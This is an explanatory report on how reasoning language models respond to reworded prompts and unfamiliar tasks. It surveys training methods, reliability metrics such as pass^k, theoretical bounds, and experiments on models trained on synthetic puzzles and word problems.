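# Prompt Sensitivity and Training-Distribution Mismatch in Reasoning Models

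## Prompts, training data and extended reasoning

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of writing, and the resulting model can translate, summarise, write software and answer exam questions. Researchers therefore class language models as foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Since 2024, developers have also trained language models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These reasoning models are much more accurate in mathematics, programming and science than the models they replaced.

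Reasoning models may still have two weaknesses of older models. One is prompt sensitivity, which means that a model's answer can change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. The other is that a model can fail on tasks unlike those in its training. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". A company that lets a model handle such requests needs the same result either way. They also write that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. Both weaknesses also matter for testing, because a model's score on one set of wordings and tasks may not hold for others.

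### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During pre-training, developers run the model on existing text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the continuation may be an answer or five more questions.

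A model's prompt is all the text it receives, including the user's question, any instructions or examples, and the spacing, punctuation and layout. The model computes its output from all of this text and doesn't receive the meaning separately, so even a trivial edit changes the input and can shift the probabilities of different outputs. It takes an experiment to find out whether the shift is large enough to change an answer.

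In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) improved models' answers to hard questions by putting eight examples with worked solutions in the prompt. The model then wrote out its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This change alone allowed PaLM 540B, a large Google model, to set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so a series of easier predictions replaces one hard one.

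Reasoning models get this habit from training. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries problems and a program rewards the answers it can confirm as correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the version used by DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese laboratory. The developers started with a base model and sampled a group of 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. To score an attempt, the developers subtracted the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and that of the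 others less probable. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The DeepSeek developers also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between set markers, but placed no condition on its content. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and the responses grew steadily longer. This is extended reasoning, in which the model uses more text, and so more computation, for a single answer.

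The *International AI Safety Report* gives as an example a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without extended reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the continuing dispute over whether such text counts as reasoning. Tests that use reworded prompts or unfamiliar tasks mostly evaluate the answers, so their results do not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

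### Prompt sensitivity and its look-alikes

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or accuracy caused by rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the term in much the same way. Early tests found gaps as large as 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Answers and accuracy are different measures. If a rewording makes ten out of a hundred answers wrong and corrects ten others, twenty answers have changed but accuracy is the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one, which it calls "flips".

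Random variation between runs is easy to mistake for an effect of prompt wording. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and changed nothing between runs. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token, because rounding and hardware scheduling still vary. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences then grew.

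To test for prompt sensitivity, researchers can repeat the unchanged prompt and check whether rewording it changes the output more than repetition does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) made that comparison for models that score a robot's progress from images of it at work. Repeated calls with one instruction gave an average standard deviation of 0.09, and paraphrases of the instruction gave 0.52. Stability under repetition can hide sensitivity to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a fixed dataset, and each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, but two similar wordings produced lists that, for some models, barely overlapped.

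A paraphrase can itself serve as the control. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. That looks like gender bias until one sees that paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. (Without repeated runs of the original prompt, a flip rate of this kind counts run-to-run noise along with the effect of wording.)

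When a prompt is ambiguous, two different answers may both be reasonable, and the fault lies partly with the person who wrote it. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared bare prompts with prompts that named the task and the permitted answers, using ten wordings of each. For one small Llama base model on a multiple-choice exam, clear instructions cut the standard deviation across wordings from 14.4 points to 0.6. On a set of news articles, they brought no such reduction, and accuracy was lower. Vague prompts therefore explain a good part, but not all, of the sensitivity in older studies, many of which used them. The models tested were small and did not use extended reasoning, and the proportions may well differ in larger ones.

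Rewording a problem can also make it harder, which can itself lower accuracy. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore separates its edited mathematics problems into two sets. The original solution method still works in one set but not in the other, where edits raised the degree of a polynomial, for example, or made a number too large to try every case. *RIDE* (2025) checks whether difficulty explains the drop by changing only the surface wording of questions and sorting them by difficulty. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on easy, medium and hard questions, which suggests that the new wording caused the drop.

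### The training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of texts and tasks its developers trained it on, and how often each kind occurred. An input is out-of-distribution if it is absent from that range or very rare in it. Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways. For example, if a model's training contained only products of numbers up to three digits, written in numerals, then multiplying nine-digit numbers would be a shift in length, because the operation is the same but takes more steps. "Forty-one times twelve" would be a shift in format. Division would be a shift in task, because it needs a procedure the model never practised in training. A model may handle any one of these shifts and fail at another, so a claim that it generalises should specify the kind of shift.

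Reasoning models are pre-trained on a huge range of writing, but their reinforcement learning covers the much narrower set of problems that a program can check. When DeepSeek-AI gave a pre-trained model only this reinforcement learning, the model did poorly at writing and open-domain questions, and DeepSeek-AI added further training stages to fix this. A task can therefore be familiar from pre-training and still be outside the range of tasks on which the model learned to reason at length.

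For most released models, outsiders can only guess where the training distribution ends. The *International AI Safety Report* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent. It also notes weaker results on "unusual problems" and in languages that are rarer in the data, though it only covers evidence from before December 2025. Formal accounts of distribution shift and experiments on models with fully known training data are largely ways to work around this lack of information.

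### Where the two limits overlap

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's responses differ between two prompts, while distribution mismatch is how much a prompt differs from the training data. The same edit can involve both, because unusual wording is also rare in the training data.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adam's Law* with questions from GSM8K. They had a model write 20 paraphrases of each question, kept the one with the most common words and the one with the rarest, and discarded any set in which at least one of three human annotators doubted that the meaning was the same. DeepSeek-V3 answered 71.54% of the common versions correctly and 63.55% of the rare ones. The gap was similar for GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Whenever a model solved the rare version, it also solved the common one, and run-to-run noise alone is unlikely to produce such a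 one-sided pattern.

Lu and colleagues measured rarity indirectly, using word frequencies from public collections of text in place of the models' undisclosed training data. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) gives some support for this substitution, since every base model in that study assigned lower probability to sentences whose words were rarer by similar public counts. Part of the eight-point gap may still reflect reading difficulty, because questions with rarer words may be harder for people as well as models to read. Lu and colleagues also did not test reasoning models, so their experiment cannot show whether extended reasoning would have closed the gap.

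Prompt sensitivity and training-distribution mismatch can occur separately. *Fragile Reasoning* rewrites school problems by changing "$5" to "5 dollars" or renaming the characters. Both versions use common wording and the task is familiar, so rarity is a poor explanation for any changes in the model's answers. Conversely, a newly invented card game can have clear rules in short everyday sentences and still require play that no training text contains. Better wording would not help there. A task that is new to people is also not necessarily new to a model. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. There was no existing solution to train on, but the model could draw on a great deal of other mathematics in its training data.

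### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When attempts at the same task can differ, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where each request gets one try. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can identify a correct attempt among several.

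If a model is right on a task 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that four attempts all fail is 0.03^4, less than one in a million. The probability that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is therefore 1 − 0.03^4, or almost 100%. The probability that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.97^4, or about 88.5%. With twenty attempts, the probability that all succeed (pass^20) falls to about 54%.

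Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 21%. Pass@4 is 100% because, with only two failures, every group of four includes at least one success. *Bank-World* (2026) cautions that using pass^k to forecast new attempts requires assuming that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions.

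Average accuracy over many tasks doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always fails the same tasks. A model that always solves 97 tasks in 100 and never solves the other three has 97% accuracy, and its pass@4 and pass^4 are also both 97%. A wider gap between pass@4 and pass^4 means that more of the failures are due to chance on each attempt. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had almost the same accuracy on a single run, 28% and 29%. Over eight runs, Gemini solved 18% of the tasks every time (its pass^8), while Kimi solved none of them every time. Stronger models also have a lower pass^k than average accuracy. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 office tasks twenty times each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% with a pass^20 of 47.5%.

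Neither measure isolates prompt sensitivity. With one fixed prompt, pass^k measures variation between runs but not the effect of wording. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and phrases things differently each time, so pass^k there combines the effects of wording and run-to-run variation. Rabanser and colleagues score repeated runs of one instruction separately from runs on five paraphrases of it.

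### Reducing a limit and removing it

For reasoning models, a limit persists if a gap remains when the model is allowed to reason at length, even if the gap is smaller than before. If a change of format once lowered a model's score by 20 points and now lowers it by 2, extended reasoning or better training has reduced the limit by 90% but not removed it. The limit would be removed if rewording a prompt changed the results no more than rerunning it, or if the model did as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones of equal difficulty, and if this held beyond the wordings and tasks used in training. Rabanser and colleagues found a pattern of reduction in models released up to mid-2026. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

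A shrinking gap between wordings can also be misleading, because a gap has little room to appear when a model answers nearly every question correctly in every wording. A gap that vanishes on an easy test may return on a harder one. Current scores also cannot establish how well a model could perform after further training. The difference between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model finds some solutions only sometimes, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits performance after further training.

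The same work warns against concluding from a perfect score that a model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 86% will still pass all 20 of 20 trials about 5% of the time, so showing that a limit is gone takes far more trials than showing that it has shrunk.

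## Why reasoning steps might inherit the limits of training

Several theoretical arguments suggest that some of the habits a model acquires by predicting ordinary text survive in its chain of thought after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One might expect this training to erase them, because it favours correct answers however unusual their wording. The arguments vary in strength, and one of the proofs has a gap.

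### Training to predict probable text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrow from biology and cognitive science the principle that a system's strengths and weaknesses reflect the problem that shaped it. For example, human spines evolved in four-legged animals, so walking upright can cause back pain. Language models were shaped by predicting the next word of Internet text, but people now use them to solve equations. McCoy and colleagues therefore expect models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex. They also expect higher accuracy when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

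The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which people use on online forums to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2. The two are equally simple, but a model will have seen far more examples of a shift of 13.

The argument about probable answers uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output with the highest P(output | input), which also has the highest P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor is how well a candidate fits the coded message. The second is how common the candidate is as text, regardless of the message. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and the second should make no difference. But neural networks rarely produce an exact zero. Suppose a fluent wrong sentence is 1,000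 times as common as the right one, and the model puts the fit at 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.002 for the wrong one. The ratio of the right sentence's product to the wrong one's is then 0.9 to 2, so the model chooses the wrong sentence. If the wrong sentence's fit is 0.0002 instead, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.2, and the model chooses the right one. A model that more accurately estimates how well sentences fit the cipher will therefore make fewer such errors, even if it favors common text as strongly as before.

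GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as decoding the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Its accuracy on a simple cipher was 51% when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave much as if they carried out the Bayes calculation internally, and that rare tasks are harder for models, not impossible. They also attribute prompt sensitivity to this training, because a model that learned from exact sequences of words should respond to the exact sequence in its prompt.

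Their analysis leaves out all training after pre-training, on the grounds that pre-training lasts much longer. This omission matters more for reasoning models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) returned to the question with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and suggested two ways a preference for probable text could affect a chain of thought. The model generates each step as it generates any other text, so it may generate a probable wrong step instead of an improbable correct one. And if it chooses between several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that leads to a more ordinary-looking answer. McCoy and colleagues could not check either suggestion because OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, but they cite an earlier study by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy that found probability effects in models' step-by-step reasoning text.

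Working in steps should also make rare tasks easier, because each step can be ordinary even if the whole task is rare. To undo a shift of 2, a model can write that the letter two places before K is I, then move on to the next letter. But working in steps doesn't make the decoded sentence any more probable, and the model still has to write it. Extended reasoning should therefore help more with rare tasks than with improbable answers, which is roughly the pattern McCoy and colleagues measured on o1.

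The argument's main weakness is that it predicts the direction of the gap between probable and improbable answers but not its size. Gaps of half a point and 40 points would both be consistent with it.

### Joining steps learned separately

A chain of thought adds no new information about the world, so it is not obvious why it should help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look for the reason in what tends to appear together in training text. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but pages on countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can combine two associations it has seen many times if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris".

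Suppose A influences C only through B. Then P(C | A) is the sum, over all values of B, of P(C | B) × P(B | A). Let each variable be yes or no. If A is yes, B is yes 90% of the time. C is yes 80% of the time when B is yes, and 20% of the time when B is no. When A is yes, the chance that C is yes is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model trained without examples of A and C together has no direct basis for this figure and might estimate 0.5. If it first generates a value for B and then estimates C, its estimates average 0.74.

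Prystawski and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate than guessing directly. The proof assumes that the variables form a single chain, that the training data contain only neighbouring pairs, and that the probabilities meet a symmetry condition. It also assumes that the model is the exact optimum of a training objective that also pulls every estimate towards an even guess, so the model learns each link imperfectly. If every learned link is 80% truth and 20% even guess, the estimate in the example is about 0.65, which is better than 0.5 but short of 0.74.

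Longer chains keep less of the difference between the truth and an even guess. If each link keeps 80% of it, two links keep 64% (0.8²) and ten keep about 11% (0.8^10). A long chain of imperfect steps can therefore be more accurate than a direct guess but still only slightly better than an even guess.

Prystawski and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on ten artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, and never showed them certain pairs of variables together. When the training samples showed clusters of variables that influence one another, the models estimated the relationships between the separated variables more accurately by first generating intermediate variables of their own choosing and averaging over ten attempts. With only one or two attempts, these estimates varied so much that direct guesses were better. When each sample contained nearly all the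 variables, the intermediate steps did not help substantially. When the clusters grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the models learned no reliable links and mostly based their estimates on how often each variable was yes overall.

Reasoning can join steps that a model has learned, but it does not supply a missing one. In the three-variable example, if the training data never include B and C together, the model assigns C a probability of 0.5 regardless of B. The chain then gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the direct guess. Likewise, a model that has learned nothing about the weather in Paris can correctly name it as the capital of France but still has to guess its climate.

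It is harder to say how often large reasoning models lack a step. A model may reach the same conclusion another way, for example by working out the climate of Paris from its latitude and distance from the sea, or the prompt may contain the missing fact. The theory also covers only links between particular variables, and Prystawski and colleagues leave general rules to future work. A model that has learned such a rule, like subtracting the shift from each letter's position, has a step that works for shift ciphers it has never seen. Reinforcement learning can make a rare step more common, but only if some attempt contains it and is rewarded.

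### Bounds on error when the data change

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that a chain of thought works only as far as the test questions resemble the training data. They support this with a bound:

test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × distance + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Risk is the average loss, and B is the largest possible loss on one answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and risk is the error rate. The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of cases. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The last term accounts for chance in which n training examples were drawn, and the bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ.

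Suppose a model has a training error of 2% on 10,000 examples, and δ is 5%. The sampling term is then about 0.012. At a distance of 0.3, the bound is 0.02 + 0.6 + 0.012, so the test error is at most about 63%. At a distance of 1, the bound is about 203%, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 100%. In this example, the bound stops being informative at a distance of about 0.48. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when losses cannot be negative. Without it, the bound falls to about 33% at a distance of 0.3, but is still uninformative at a distance of 1.

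An upper bound also does not prove that a model will fail. If the training data contain only products of three-digit numbers and the test only products of nine-digit numbers, the total variation distance between them is 1. A program that performs long multiplication will get every test question right, while a table of memorised products will get every one wrong, and both results satisfy the bound. Total variation distance also ignores how much the cases differ, so the bound can be the same for a harmless rewording as for a new task. If every training question has "$5" where every test question has "5 dollars", the distance is 1, just as it would be for a switch from arithmetic to chess.

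Zhao and colleagues have another theorem that does predict failure, with the chance of success falling exponentially as a task contains more unfamiliar elements. But they assume in the proof that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which already implies exponential decline. The theorem also includes a critical threshold, but they set it at or below zero in the proof, so the decline begins with the first unfamiliar element. The evidence for their view comes from their experiments, in which they trained models on known data.

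The proof of the main bound also has a gap. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from the true average. The inequality applies to a model fixed before the examples are drawn, but training selects a model because it does well on those examples, so the proof does not cover a model fitted to the same sample. For example, a model that memorises its 10,000 training examples and gets everything else wrong has zero training error. Without any shift in the data, the bound would limit its test error to 1.2%, but its actual error on new examples could be close to 100%. Measuring the first term on fresh examples from the training distribution would repair the proof, and the distance term holds either way.

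Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a bound that covers fitted models. They use a PAC-Bayes method, which accounts for every model that training could have produced. The guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what training changed in the model. A memorised table of answers takes so many bits to describe that the bound would give no useful guarantee.

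Ordinary fine-tuning changes far too much for this method. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher model in the usual way, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, the change took 7,726 bits to describe and the training set had 456,285 problems. Their formula gives a penalty of about 9 percentage points for these figures, plus about 2 more because they scored only a sample of the problems. A description 10,000 times as long would make the main penalty about 100 times larger and the guarantee worthless. The guaranteed accuracy for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy in the four fields they tried.

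These guarantees apply to new problems from the training distribution. For a different distribution, the theorem requires a sample of problems from it with checkable answers, and the sample must have played no part in choosing the model. The penalty for description length then disappears, and with 4,096 problems and 64 attempts at each, the margin is about 2.4 points. This is an ordinary test with a margin of error, so it cannot be used to predict how a model will do in a field where nobody has tested it. Zhu and colleagues ran such tests by training a model in one field and evaluating it in another. In nine of the twelve pairings, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's. The worst result was for a model trained to write database queries, whose guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's.

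### Why equivalent prompts can give different outputs

Neither bound explains why two prompts with the same meaning should produce different outputs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* offers an explanation based on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt at each layer of the network. For two equivalent prompts, let Δh be the difference between their hidden states. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight-line function over that difference:

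change in log probability of the next token ≈ gradient · Δh

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the product is at most the length of the gradient times the length of Δh. If the gradient has length 0.01 and Δh has length 70, the log probability can change by at most 0.7, so rewording could roughly double or halve the token's probability.

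If a model brought two equivalent prompts closer together from layer to layer, Δh would be small and the outputs would be nearly the same. An image classifier in the study similarly drew together pictures of the same kind of object through most of its layers. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* concludes that language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent prompts apart.

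The comparison is less clear than it looks because the image features were scaled to length 1, and the language model's hidden states cannot have been, since vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which may account for some of the growth. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation. And this is again only an upper bound, because two hidden states can be far apart in directions that don't affect the next token.

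An intervention gives more direct evidence. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between equivalent prompts, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66. Doing so three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or a factor of about 2 in probability. All 11 models in the study showed the same pattern. The effect of wording therefore passes through the hidden states, although copying one state over the other was bound to make the outputs more alike. The experiment does not explain why training keeps the hidden states of equivalent prompts apart.

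The account also covers only one token, and the largest models had 4 billion parameters. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. It could begin by restating the question in a standard form, which would remove much of the effect of the original wording. Alternatively, a small difference in the first sentence could lead it to a different method and a different answer.

### What theory leaves to experiment

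To decide between those possibilities, researchers would need to let reasoning models finish reasoning and compare their final answers across different wordings of the same prompt. They would also need to measure how strongly the models favor common tasks and probable answers, ideally on pairs of tasks that differ only in how common they are.

Missing steps are harder to study in released models, because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Researchers who train their own model can leave out a chosen step and see whether the model finds a way around it, then add a few examples and measure how many it needs to learn the step. None of the proofs establishes a minimum error for unfamiliar tasks without assuming one, so broad enough training might still cover nearly every step people need in practice.

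## Experiments on models trained on known data

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so some researchers generate their own and train a new model only on that data. They then know exactly which tasks are out of distribution. They can leave out one kind of task, test the model on it, and compare the result with that of an otherwise identical model trained with the task included. If the model fails only when the task is missing from its training data, the omission caused the failure.

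These experiments can take hundreds of training runs, so the models are small. The tasks are artificial, which lets a program generate as many examples as the researchers need and check every step of the working.

Two studies of models trained on known data seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues' total-variation bound cannot by itself predict failure, but in their experiments chains of thought broke down almost as soon as a test departed from the training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities well beyond its pre-training data if the practice problems are only slightly too hard for it.

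### Letter puzzles

Zhao and colleagues built a set of letter puzzles called DataAlchemy, based mainly on two operations. Rotation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A position shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Most puzzles require two operations in a row. The model writes the result of the first operation as its chain of thought, then the final string. For a rotation followed by a shift, it should write NCCYR and then CCYRN.

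The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. When the test used a pair of operations from the training data, the models got both the working and the answer exactly right in 100% of puzzles. That fell to 0.01% when training covered three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, and to 0% when the test included an operation absent from training. The pattern was similar at every model size.

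That 0% was unavoidable because the prompts name the operations only as F1 and F2. Neither a model nor a person could infer that F2 means a shift without having seen it before.

The 0.01% accuracy is more informative, because the models had practised both operations. Suppose the pair missing from training is a double rotation, which turns APPLE into NCCYR and then back into APPLE. The models wrote the correct first string every time, but then tended to apply a shift, as they had after every rotation in training, which gives CCYRN. The few correct answers were luck, because rotation and shift have the same effect on some strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, and when Zhao and colleagues excluded such strings, no correct answers remained.

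In another test, a model trained only on rotation followed by shift had to do the shift first. It still rotated first, so it got every intermediate string wrong, but every answer was right because the order doesn't affect the result (PPLEA also rotates to CCYRN). A test that graded only answers would have missed the error. Zhao and colleagues then added an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter. A model trained on shift followed by reversal and tested on the opposite order got all the working and all the answers wrong.

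Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed completely on other lengths, scoring 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ to rotate and shift, one model answered TYYV, which has four letters, instead of TYYDV. Changing the number of steps caused similar failures. When asked for a single rotation of AABD, a model trained on double rotations answered AABD, the right answer for two rotations. Training on texts of varied lengths helped the model handle new string lengths.

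To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens into the prompts, or deleted or replaced existing ones. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of the prompt, and insertions reduced it the most. These results are only loosely related to prompt sensitivity, because deleting a letter from APPLE, or the name of an operation, creates a different problem. Changes to the rest of the prompt, which are the closest to rewording, had less effect.

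The models recovered from some of these failures very quickly. They began solving unseen pairs after further training in which those pairs made up about 3 in every 20,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But a model that had only memorised the new examples would still fail on other strings, so the recovery suggests that the models learned the new pairs as rules. Extra training worked less well when the strings were new arrangements of familiar letters, and it helped little if they differed from the added examples in three places.

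The small models learned by imitating worked examples, without reinforcement learning, and their working was usually a single string, so they are not reasoning models in the sense that DeepSeek-R1 is. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two larger pre-trained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. On the missing pair, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. Before testing, however, the researchers fine-tuned both models on puzzle examples, about 3 million of them counting repeats, judging by the researchers' settings. The fine-tuning taught the models to write the same short working and may have overwritten more general behavior.

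### More varied practice

In a later study, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results on similar puzzles. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on strings of six Greek letters, using five operations that included reversing the string and removing duplicates. After training on about 1,660 examples with three operations each, the model solved 99% of new three-step puzzles, 89% of seven-step puzzles and 79% of nine-step puzzles. A version trained to answer without writing out any steps solved 5% of the nine-step puzzles.

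Liang and colleagues also tested recombination. They removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples, so it appeared only on its own, and then tested the model on longer chains that could include it. Accuracy on nine-step puzzles ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

Model size cannot explain the contrast with DataAlchemy, since the Qwen3 model that scored 0.01% was more than three times as large. The variety of the training data is a likelier cause. If a model sees only three pairs of operations, the rule "always shift after a rotation" fits every example just as well as the rule "follow the prompt". Training on five operations in many different orders leaves fewer such shortcuts. The operation names may also have helped, because Liang and colleagues used abbreviations such as "Rev" and "Dup", which a pre-trained model may partly understand.

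The layout of the working also affected accuracy. At each step, the model repeated the current string and the list of operations still to do. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 85% to 68% in the recombination tests. But DataAlchemy's working contains the same information, so a missing record can't explain the failures there.

Accuracy still fell from 99.3% on three-step puzzles to 79% on nine-step puzzles. If each step had stayed as reliable as it was in the three-step puzzles, accuracy on nine steps would have been about 98% (0.993³), so the individual steps must have become less reliable as the chains grew.

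### Word problems built from dependency graphs

Zhang and colleagues used problems closer to school mathematics. A program draws a dependency graph, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another. It then adds numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. In one example, the reader has to work out that a city has 16 medical schools, an unknown number of high schools, and two more elementary schools than high schools. The city has 22 schools in all, so it has 2 high schools. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can appear in any of the three settings.

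Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model then solved nearly all new problems in that range within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer and every intermediate quantity were right.

This starting point already differs from DataAlchemy, where models trained on a single length could not go beyond it at all. Here, a model trained on a range of lengths could sometimes go slightly beyond that range, even without reinforcement learning.

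### The edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to copies of the model, giving each copy about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the copy was trained on. The model could already find these solutions within 128 attempts, and training made it more likely to find them on the first.

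On harder problems, the result depended on which problems the model practiced on. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had never seen at any stage of training. When the practice problems came from the top of the pre-training range, or had 17 to 20 operations, rewards hardly rose during training.

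The scoring method helps explain why. Attempts were scored in groups of six and, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group contains at least one success about 47% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is only 0.6%.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence, meaning problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many. This range shifts to harder problems as the model improves, so they advise developers to retest the model during training and replace the practice problems.

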